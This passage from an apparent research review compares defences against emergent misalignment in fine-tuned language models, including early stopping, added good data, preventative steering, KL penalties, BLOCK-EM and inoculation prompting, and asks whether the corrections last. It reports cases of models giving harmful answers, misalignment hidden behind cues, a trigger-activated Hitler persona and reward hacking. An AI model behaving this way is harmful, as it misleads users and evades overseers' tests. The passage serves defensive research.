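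Schreiber and Goldstein count a model as emergently misaligned only if it scores significantly worse after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. Two of the 12 open models were misaligned in both training runs and three more in one of two, for a total of seven misaligned runs. In each, they looked for the last saved copy that was not yet significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. On average, those copies had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, for example, the copy came from step 8 of 40 and had learned 93.3% of the task. Stopping early meant giving up more of the task in two of the seven runs, where the copies had learned 75% and 87%.

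They couldn't save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 3% of the usual value. That removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping requires no change to the data or the loss, but the developer has to find the right moment to stop. Schreiber and Goldstein chose that moment using the same sentences they used to decide whether a model was misaligned, so some of the "safe" copies may have passed partly by luck. They also had a matching set of secure code for comparison, and a developer with good answers to the same questions would probably train on those instead. Early stopping worked less well on medical data, where it avoided misalignment in 67% of cases. They conclude that misalignment is harder to separate from the task when the subject of the training data is closer to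 misalignment.

### Adding good examples

Kaczér and colleagues recommend mixing good answers to general questions into the fine-tuning data. In the simple version, they draw these answers at random from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of prompts and answers. They prefer to select answers that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give.

To do this, they measure the average loss per token of each candidate answer d under the original model and under several models that they have deliberately misaligned. (Perplexity is the exponential of this loss, so they call the difference a perplexity gap.) The score is

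s(d) = (average loss under the misaligned models − loss under the original) / (loss under the original + ε)

Suppose an answer has a loss of 1.0 under the original model and losses of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6 under three misaligned ones. Without the small constant ε, its score is (1.5 − 1.0) / 1.0 = 0.5. An answer with a loss of 2.0 under the original model and 2.5 under the misaligned ones has the same gap of 0.5 but scores only 0.25. The constant stops answers from ranking highly just because their loss under the original model is very low, which can happen with short answers.

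Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Training on many refusals made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues removed any answer with a word like "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. In most of their tests, they added 270 examples to a training set of 5,400, an increase of 5%.

The misaligned models used for scoring had never seen the dataset being tested, so a company that offers fine-tuning could prepare the examples once and reuse them for every customer. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 for 100 fine-tuning runs. The scoring estimate doesn't include training the misaligned models, but three more runs would add only a few GPU-hours.

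These examples are disambiguating data, like the good health advice that Wang and colleagues used to repair their insecure-code model. The theoretical argument for interpretability began with tasks for which nobody can get such data, but anyone can download it for emergent misalignment. Adding data therefore has an advantage here that it wouldn't have in the professor–nurse problem, where the examples that would help are missing, or in judging statements whose truth nobody can check.

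### Preventative steering against the simpler methods

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on four datasets: insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. They tested each defence on general questions and on new questions from the training subject. The only interpretability method they tested was preventative steering with an "evil" persona vector. The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. "Removed" is the percentage reduction in misaligned answers to general questions. "Kept" is the rate of misaligned answers within the training subject, as a percentage of the rate after ordinary fine-tuning.

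| Defence | Removed, 7B | Kept, 7B | Removed, 32B | Kept, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92 | 49 | 93 | 37 |
| Preventative steering, α = 5 | 97 | 53 | 98 | 24 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42 | 93 | 80 | 66 |
| Random good data, 5% | 87 | 99 | 82 | 91 |
| Selected good data, 5% | 94 | 102 | 87 | 91 |
| Selected good data, 50% | 98 | 100 | 98 | 91 |

On the 7B model, preventative steering removed slightly more misalignment than 5% selected data (96.6% against 94.3%), but only the selected data left the trained behaviour intact. A penalty on the distance between the new and original activations had almost no effect.

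In the medical advice tests, ordinary fine-tuning made 19.75% of the 7B model's general answers misaligned. Steering reduced this to 0.17% and selected data to 1.48%. The model learned its task in full with selected data but not with steering. On new medical questions, 51.73% of its answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, 52.35% with selected data and 29.67% with steering. Steering reduced task learning even more for legal advice, where the rate fell from 22.73% to 3.93%, but had little effect on it for insecure code.

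Part of this loss comes from the choice of steering strength. Kaczér and colleagues used a coefficient of 5 throughout because it gave the strongest and most consistent protection. With a coefficient of 1.5 on the medical data, 1.46% of general answers and 49.53% of medical answers were misaligned, both about as good as with selected data. Only 1.12% of general answers were incoherent, against 10.62% with selected data. So steering could reasonably have won on this dataset, but not on legal or security advice, where even a coefficient of 1 substantially reduced in-domain performance and left more than 8% of general answers misaligned.

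The main weakness of adding selected data is that it leaves more answers incoherent than steering or the KL penalty does. Averaged over the four datasets, 18% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent after ordinary fine-tuning, 13% with selected data, 4% with steering and 1% with the KL penalty. Since incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, selected data may look somewhat better than it is. However, fine-tuning on correct code or correct security advice also made about 10% of answers incoherent, so some of the incoherence is unrelated to misalignment.

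The 32B model is a fairer test in one respect, because Kaczér and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the smaller model. Adding 5% selected data removed less misalignment than steering and left 7.89% of general answers misaligned after medical training. Random data did nearly as well as selected data on average, and selecting by score without filtering out refusals did worse than choosing at random on three of the four datasets. The amount of good data seems to matter more than how the developer chooses it, at least at this size. Adding 50% selected data protected the model as well as steering did and kept 91% of its in-domain behaviour, but it meant training on 50% more examples, which isn't negligible.

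Every figure in this comparison comes from a single training run. Kaczér and colleagues report the misalignment rate for the KL penalty on legal advice twice with the same setting, as 2.21% in one place and 2.96% in another. This difference is nearly as large as some of the gaps between the best methods, so the ranking of steering and selected data on general misalignment is uncertain. The in-domain performance gap is much larger, and it appears on three of the four datasets in the smaller model and on all four in the larger one.

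### Whether keeping the bad habit matters

It's less clear that this gap should count against steering. The in-domain task is to give dangerous medical advice or write insecure code, and a company that sells fine-tuning might prefer that its customers' models not learn to do that. Kaczér and colleagues want a defence that removes only the broad misalignment, so they rate a method lower if it also stops the model learning the in-domain task. A persona vector for "evil" probably represents some of what makes the advice harmful, and if so, steering should reduce both the broad misalignment and the harmful advice.

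In the reward-hacking experiment, by contrast, Wichers and colleagues wanted to remove the narrow habit, so they counted inoculation as a success when the model hacked less and solved more problems. The same result can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the developer wants the model to keep the behavior shown in the training answers.

Harmless tasks give a better idea of how much a defence interferes with learning. Kaczér and colleagues made one by redefining arithmetic operators. In an easy version, plus and times swap meanings, so that (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 comes to 8 instead of 10. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7B model solved 30% to 38% of the redefined problems, depending on the version. It did about as well with preventative steering, inoculation or added data. With the KL penalty, it solved at most 1%, no better than before training.

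The complete failure is a little surprising, because the calculation above suggests that a penalty with their λ of 0.1 should lower the model's confidence in the new answer without preventing it from learning. The way they scaled the penalty or the short training run may explain some of it. Still, the result shows that a setting that works well against misalignment can block a legitimate task.

The KL penalty did no such harm on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 41.6%, the KL penalty 44.6%, and preventative steering 48.8%. The improvement from steering persisted across five training runs. Nobody seems to know why adding an evil vector helps a model learn Faroese, but Kaczér and colleagues suggest that it may prevent overfitting.

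Steering did badly only when the training method changed to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Kaczér and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B this way on school maths problems and averaged the results of three runs.

| Training | Accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66 |
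| With preventative steering, α = 1 | 66.00 |
| With preventative steering, α = 5 | 38.33 |
| With a KL penalty | 87.66 |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00 |
| With 5% random good data | 91.30 |

The accuracy of the steered models varied by around 10 points between runs, but the damage is too large to be noise. It probably occurs because in reinforcement learning the model has to solve the problem while the vector disturbs its activations, and if it rarely succeeds, there are few good answers to reward. In ordinary fine-tuning the answers are fixed, so the vector affects only how the model learns to predict them. Telling the model that it is an evil assistant did no comparable harm, so the vector evidently disrupts more than the prompt does.

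The maths problems contain nothing evil for steering to prevent, so this experiment measures only side effects. But developers worry most about reward hacking in reinforcement learning, so a method that fails there has limited use. Wichers and colleagues tested only ordinary fine-tuning, but they suggest a version of inoculation for reinforcement learning in which the model answers the normal prompt and the request for bad behaviour is added to the prompt only when training updates the weights. A developer might similarly be able to add the steering vector only during the update, though the maths experiment didn't try this.

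### BLOCK-EM against four alternatives

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM, their penalty on the growth of selected SAE features, with inoculation prompting, preventative steering, a KL penalty and steering at test time. For the last of these, they tried both SAE features and a linear probe and reported whichever did better. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on six kinds of bad data and varied the strength of each method. For each setting they calculated two numbers, averaged over the six datasets:

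misalignment removed = (EM₀ − EM_λ) / EM₀

change in task performance = (Ad_λ − Ad₀) / Ad₀

EM is the rate of misaligned answers to general questions, and Ad is the rate at which the model gives the bad in-domain answers it was trained to give. The subscript 0 refers to ordinary fine-tuning and λ to the defence at a given strength. If a defence lowered EM from 40% to 10% and Ad from 80% to 72%, the relative reduction in EM would be 0.75 and the relative change in Ad would be −0.10.

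Plotting one number against the other gives a curve for each method. Comparing curves is better than comparing methods at a single setting because the result doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky choice of strength. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report that BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than all four alternatives for a similar loss in task performance. They also plotted a version that adds the incoherence rate to the misalignment rate, to account for incoherent answers.

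The paper compares BLOCK-EM with the alternatives only in graphs, so it is hard to tell how large its advantage is. The paper lists the strengths tried for the KL penalty, from 0.01 to 1, but not those tried for preventative steering. The methods also use different amounts of information, since BLOCK-EM relies on a long search for features, while preventative steering needs little more than a description of the trait. Preventative steering might have done better with a direction built from the same 20 features. Testing this would also help show whether BLOCK-EM's advantage comes from the penalty or from the search.

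### Two papers with different winners

The two studies mostly agree about the methods they both tested. In both, a KL penalty and preventative steering can remove a lot of misalignment, but they often reduce in-domain performance considerably. The studies differ on which method is best because each one's best method wasn't tested in the other. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test BLOCK-EM or CAFT, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu didn't test added data.

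| | Kaczér and colleagues | Ustaomeroglu and Qu |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended method | Selected good data | BLOCK-EM |
| Main models in the comparison | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Misalignment removed (%) | 94.3 (7B) | 93 |
| Change in in-domain performance (%) | about +2 (7B) | −4.14 |
| Change in incoherence (percentage points) | about −5 (7B) | +2.72 |
| Training runs per result | 1 | 2 per dataset |

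The headline figures are close and slightly better for added data, but we can't tell from them which method is better because the studies used different models, training data, test questions and judges. Kaczér and colleagues also started from a much lower rate of misalignment on insecure code (4.01%), so a reduction of 90% or more depends on a small number of answers.

In both comparisons, the researchers' own method performed best. Kaczér and colleagues developed their data selection in stages, adding the refusal filter after seeing that refusals made answers less coherent. They tested inoculation with a single generic prompt, "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which they took from Tan and colleagues and put in the system message. Wichers and colleagues had found that wording matters a lot, and that putting the instruction in the user's message did less damage to capabilities. A more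 specific request might have removed considerably more than 42% of the misalignment on the 7B model, although it might also have removed more of the bad advice. I therefore don't treat inoculation's poor result there as representative.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu guarded against one form of bias towards their own method by testing on 29 prompts that they hadn't used to choose features. But they also put much more work into BLOCK-EM, including tests of 15 sets of features, than anyone is likely to put into a baseline. Neither group did anything improper, since most researchers know their own method best. An independent comparison, with the same effort spent on tuning each method, would be more convincing than either group's.

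Both winning methods also need a misaligned copy of the model. Selected data uses the copy only to score examples, and random data did nearly as well on the 32B model without one. BLOCK-EM also needs an SAE and a compute-intensive search for features, unless someone has already published them for the model. Given these results, a developer who can add a few hundred good answers to the training set has little reason to start with BLOCK-EM. It could be more useful where the developer can't change the data or where suitable examples don't exist, but these experiments don't include such a case.

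It is even less certain how CAFT compares with early stopping. Schreiber and Goldstein write that CAFT offers a better trade-off between misalignment and task performance, but they base this on the CAFT researchers' results for two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters. In their own experiments, the consistent cases of emergent misalignment were in models with 235 and 671 billion parameters. They see the two methods as complementary, since a developer could remove a concept during fine-tuning and also stop training early.

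## Whether the correction lasts

Researchers usually test a corrected model right after a short training run, on general questions that have little to do with its training data. In practice, a developer may train for longer, users will ask about the subjects in the training data, and a customer may fine-tune the model again. A correction that passes the usual test can fail in any of these situations.

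### Misalignment returns under BLOCK-EM

BLOCK-EM, which penalizes changes in 20 SAE features at layer 20, prevented most emergent misalignment during one epoch (one pass through the training data). When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training with the penalty still on, misalignment gradually came back, even at high values of the penalty weight λ. In one such model, trained for two epochs on bad financial advice with λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers to the test prompts were misaligned, compared with 40% after one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning.

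A λ of 3,000 is near the low end of the range they tried, so a model under a heavier penalty might have behaved differently. L_block stayed near zero throughout, though, which suggests that the 20 features remained suppressed while the misalignment returned. This evidence is not conclusive, because the shifts are tiny to begin with. If all 20 features moved by an average of 0.042, L_block could still be as low as 0.035. A developer who monitored only those features would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

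Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

- **Drift:** the model's representations change during long training, so the 20 features no longer mean what they did at the start.
- **Rerouting:** the first 20 layers learn to carry the same tendency through other directions at layer 20, which the penalty doesn't cover.
- **Bypass:** layers 21 to 32, which the penalty's gradient never reaches, learn to produce misaligned answers from the restricted activations.

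They favour rerouting, but their evidence against drift is weak. They cite earlier work in which SAE features mostly kept their function when a base model was instruction-tuned. They also ran what they call a "lightweight sanity check", which showed that the SAE could still accurately reconstruct the re-emerged model's layer-20 activations. Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary as a whole still fits the activations, but an individual feature could have come to represent something else. A more direct test would have been to steer the re-emerged model with the original 20 features and see whether they still controlled misalignment. The paper reports only the steering scores from the original search for those features.

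The evidence against bypass is better. Misalignment still returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the first 20, so it can return without changes to the later layers. Those layers may still contribute when they are trained, since freezing them had helped a lot in the one-epoch experiments.

The researchers also used *activation patching*, which means running two models on the same text and copying activations from one into the other. At each token the re-emerged model generated, they replaced its layer-20 activation with the original model's and kept its trained layers 21 to 32 unchanged. Misalignment fell from about 32% to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The trained later layers evidently can't produce the misalignment when they receive the original model's activations.

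In another patching experiment, they replaced activations only on the prompt, one layer at a time. Patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. They treat this as weak evidence that the problem starts early in the network, but it may be even weaker, because early patches would tend to have larger effects wherever the problem was. An early patch changes the prompt information available to the generated tokens at every later layer, while a patch near the end changes very little of it.

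Freezing and patching both suggest that the misaligned signal is already present at layer 20, which is equally consistent with rerouting and drift. To look for rerouting specifically, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their feature search on the re-emerged model. The 20 most promising features had an average steering score of 14 points, compared with 24 for the original set. These features had changed during training and could still control misalignment, as expected under rerouting.

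They then trained for several epochs again, penalizing the old and new features together as a set of 100. Misalignment stayed lower than with the original 20 features, although they describe the protection as only partly restored. Larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, so this comparison doesn't show that misalignment had returned through the new features. In their one-epoch comparisons, sets of the same size performed similarly wherever the features came from. A control with 100 features from the original search would help to separate the effect of the new features from the effect of set size.

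Rerouting still seems the most likely explanation, since many features can steer a model towards misalignment. If so, a developer could repeat the search whenever misalignment returned. But the repeated searches would take a lot of compute, and the growing feature set would probably start to hurt task performance.

### How much training is enough

BLOCK-EM's failure matters less if developers don't need the extra epochs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping experiments, models usually learned most of the insecure-code task before they became misaligned. A developer who combines BLOCK-EM with a short training run may therefore avoid misalignment, but partly because the run is short.

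Preventative steering has held up better over a moderately long run. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on intensely evil answers for three epochs and tested it every 50 steps. The evil score rose early and then levelled off with steering, while it rose gradually with inoculation prompting. The final scores were similar, at 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompting, but given these trends, steering might have had the lower score if training had continued.

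That result doesn't show how well inoculation works in general, because Grant and colleagues picked one of three prompts at random for each example, and a single fixed prompt protected the model better. Steering's effect also seems to weaken during training. Steering makes training push the activations away from evil, but that push nearly disappeared, as its cosine similarity with the evil vector went from −0.0226 at the start to −0.0040 at the end.

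In a related test of SHIFT, Marks and colleagues retrained the classifier on the ambiguous biographies, and it didn't go back to relying on gender. But they left the ablation in place, and without it a new classifier would presumably learn to rely on gender again.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

A model can also seem cured because the test questions don't resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this in April 2026. They applied common remedies to several models, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and asked them the standard eight questions with and without a cue from the training data. For insecure code, the cue was an instruction to format each answer as a Python string. Some of their results were:

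| Remedy and model | Harmful training data | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% good chat data, GPT-4o | Insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 80% good chat data, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 80% safe recipes, GPT-4o | Poisonous fish recipes | 0 | 8.7 (one question) |
| 10,000 good chat examples afterwards, GPT-4o | Insecure code | near 0 | 0.41 |
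| Requests that give an educational reason, GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | near 0 | 7.1 |

The mixed-data results are the most worrying. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, both models looked nearly normal on the standard questions. But with the cue, 25.0% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, and reducing the insecure code to 20% of the data only lowered the rate to 22.3%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same cue.

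For the recipe experiment, Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. They then wrote a nautical or fishing variant of each standard question. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Two other questions they highlight had rates of 4.3% and 1.4%. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, hadn't fallen, so that test would also have missed the problem.

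None of the good data in these mixtures came from the context that later triggered harmful behavior. The safe recipes contained no fish, and the chat data was general conversation, so the training data still fit the rule "be harmful in this context". Adding secure code or safe fish recipes might have removed this behavior, but it would also have contradicted the narrow task.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better than the headline finding suggests. The rate with the cue was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it, but that is about ten answers out of 2,400. For most purposes, this nearly fixes the problem, though it took up to 10,000 examples.

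Kaczér and colleagues recommend adding good answers to the training data. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is a form of data mixing, so the results for mixed data weaken the case for it too. Kaczér and colleagues asked their eight questions in three formats, but they didn't design cues to match each kind of bad advice. Their selected examples might work better than ordinary chat data, but nobody can tell from the standard questions.

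### Inoculation and its triggers

After inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training can itself trigger bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". As expected, this prompt later brought out bad behaviour, but so did harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

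In another experiment, the training data combined about 3,000 harmless examples with 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life without naming him. All 90 used a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained models called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers when asked to give their name in that format. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction largely suppressed the persona in nine of them, but when the researchers used it again at test time, the rate was close to 100%. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" set off the persona in some models.

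With a different inoculation prompt, only wording very similar to that prompt brought the persona back. General misalignment changed much less than the name did. It was 11% without inoculation, 6% after inoculation, and 13% with the inoculation prompt restored.

The correction seems to last better when a model trains on its own answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When they repeated the prompt at test time, 11.6% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had. When GPT-4.1 had written them, harmless prompts and prompts asking for the opposite no longer triggered misalignment. In a test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment rate was 3.1% when the training data included written reasoning and 6.3%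 when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same data.

These conditions are closer to reinforcement learning at AI companies. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which inoculation reduced misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production setting. In the same study, safety training on chat eliminated misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. So this problem isn't limited to small artificial datasets.

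Other remedies that don't use interpretability may have similar weaknesses. Nadaf cites an appendix in which Schreiber and Goldstein found that early stopping removed emergent misalignment in one model but only suppressed its expression in another. He also points out that inoculation made two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to misbehave when explicitly asked to.

### What this means for methods that look inside the model

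Dubiński and colleagues left out KL penalties and preventative steering because developers don't commonly use them in production. They didn't test CAFT or BLOCK-EM either. Their study therefore provides no evidence for or against the interpretability-guided methods.

BLOCK-EM finds its features with general prompts, so it could miss a feature that matters only when a question resembles the training data. But it applies its penalty to the training answers, where behavior limited to such questions would form, so it might still prevent it.

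The closest evidence comes from experiments on preventative steering by Grant and colleagues. The evil behaviour that remained despite steering was also partly conditional on the system prompt used in training, so a test that used only a different prompt would have made steering look much more effective than it was.

### Why misalignment spreads again

A defence usually ends when training ends, but the model may be fine-tuned again without it. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues found in 2026 that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment spreads after only a little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues think this happens because a model can become misaligned in general more easily than on one subject, with a smaller change to its weights and a more stable result.

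A toy example shows how this could work. Let g be a general tendency to give bad advice, and n a tendency to give it only on medical questions. Suppose n has half as much effect per unit because the model must also recognize the subject. The log-odds of a bad answer are

medical question: −4 + g + 0.5n

other question: −4 + g

Plain gradient descent on bad medical advice moves g twice as far as n at each step. Suppose a penalty holds g at 0 for the first part of training.

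| Stage | g | n | Bad medical answers (%) | Bad answers elsewhere (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| After training with g held at 0 | 0 | 8 | 50 | 1.8 |
| After more training, g still held at 0 | 0 | 16 | 98 | 1.8 |
| After more training, g free | 3.2 | 9.6 | 98 | 31 |

Starting from the second row, the model can reach 98% by changing n alone, but n has to change by 8. If g can change too, a total change of about 3.6 is enough, and gradient descent makes that smaller change. The penalty had kept the general tendency from growing, but it hadn't made the narrow solution any easier to reach.

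In this example, the damage depends on how much of the medical task the model still has to learn. A model that had already reached 98% with g at 0 would have little loss left, so removing the penalty would change it only slowly. This might favour remedies that let a model learn its task fully, though a real network can change in many more ways.

The same concern applies to CAFT, BLOCK-EM and preventative steering, which all act during training and then stop. Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept their penalty on throughout the extra epochs. Grant and colleagues made some models evil first and then trained them with steering, but the concern here is about the reverse order. Neither experiment shows what happens when a protected model trains further without protection.

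### What a durability test should contain

To test whether the correction lasts, researchers should continue training for several epochs with the intervention on, comparing the model's alignment and task performance with those of an ordinarily fine-tuned model at each stage. If misalignment returns only when the model has almost nothing left to learn, the developer can avoid it by stopping earlier, but if it returns while the model is still improving at the task, stopping earlier would mean losing some of that improvement.

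The test questions should include contexts close to the training data. For a model trained on bad medical advice, a tester could ask how to make money quickly, first without any context and then as someone who works in a hospital. The score should count only harm beyond bad medical advice, since the model may have been meant to learn to give such advice. The original model and one trained on good medical advice should answer the same questions, to show whether mentioning the hospital is enough to change the answers. Measuring rare failures would also require thousands of answers.

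Testing the correction is harder when nobody knows which training examples are bad, since the tester has to guess the cue. The tester might find candidates by reading the passages that activate the features that changed most. But Rao and colleagues found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, so a behavioural test is still needed even if the features show no sign of it.

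The tester should then remove the intervention and fine-tune the model again, once on harmless data and once on more of the original bad data. In the second case, the tester should also fine-tune the unprotected original model on the same data for comparison, because bad data can misalign that model too. If the protected model becomes misaligned much faster than the original does, the intervention has mostly hidden the problem. If it takes clearly longer, some of the protection has lasted.
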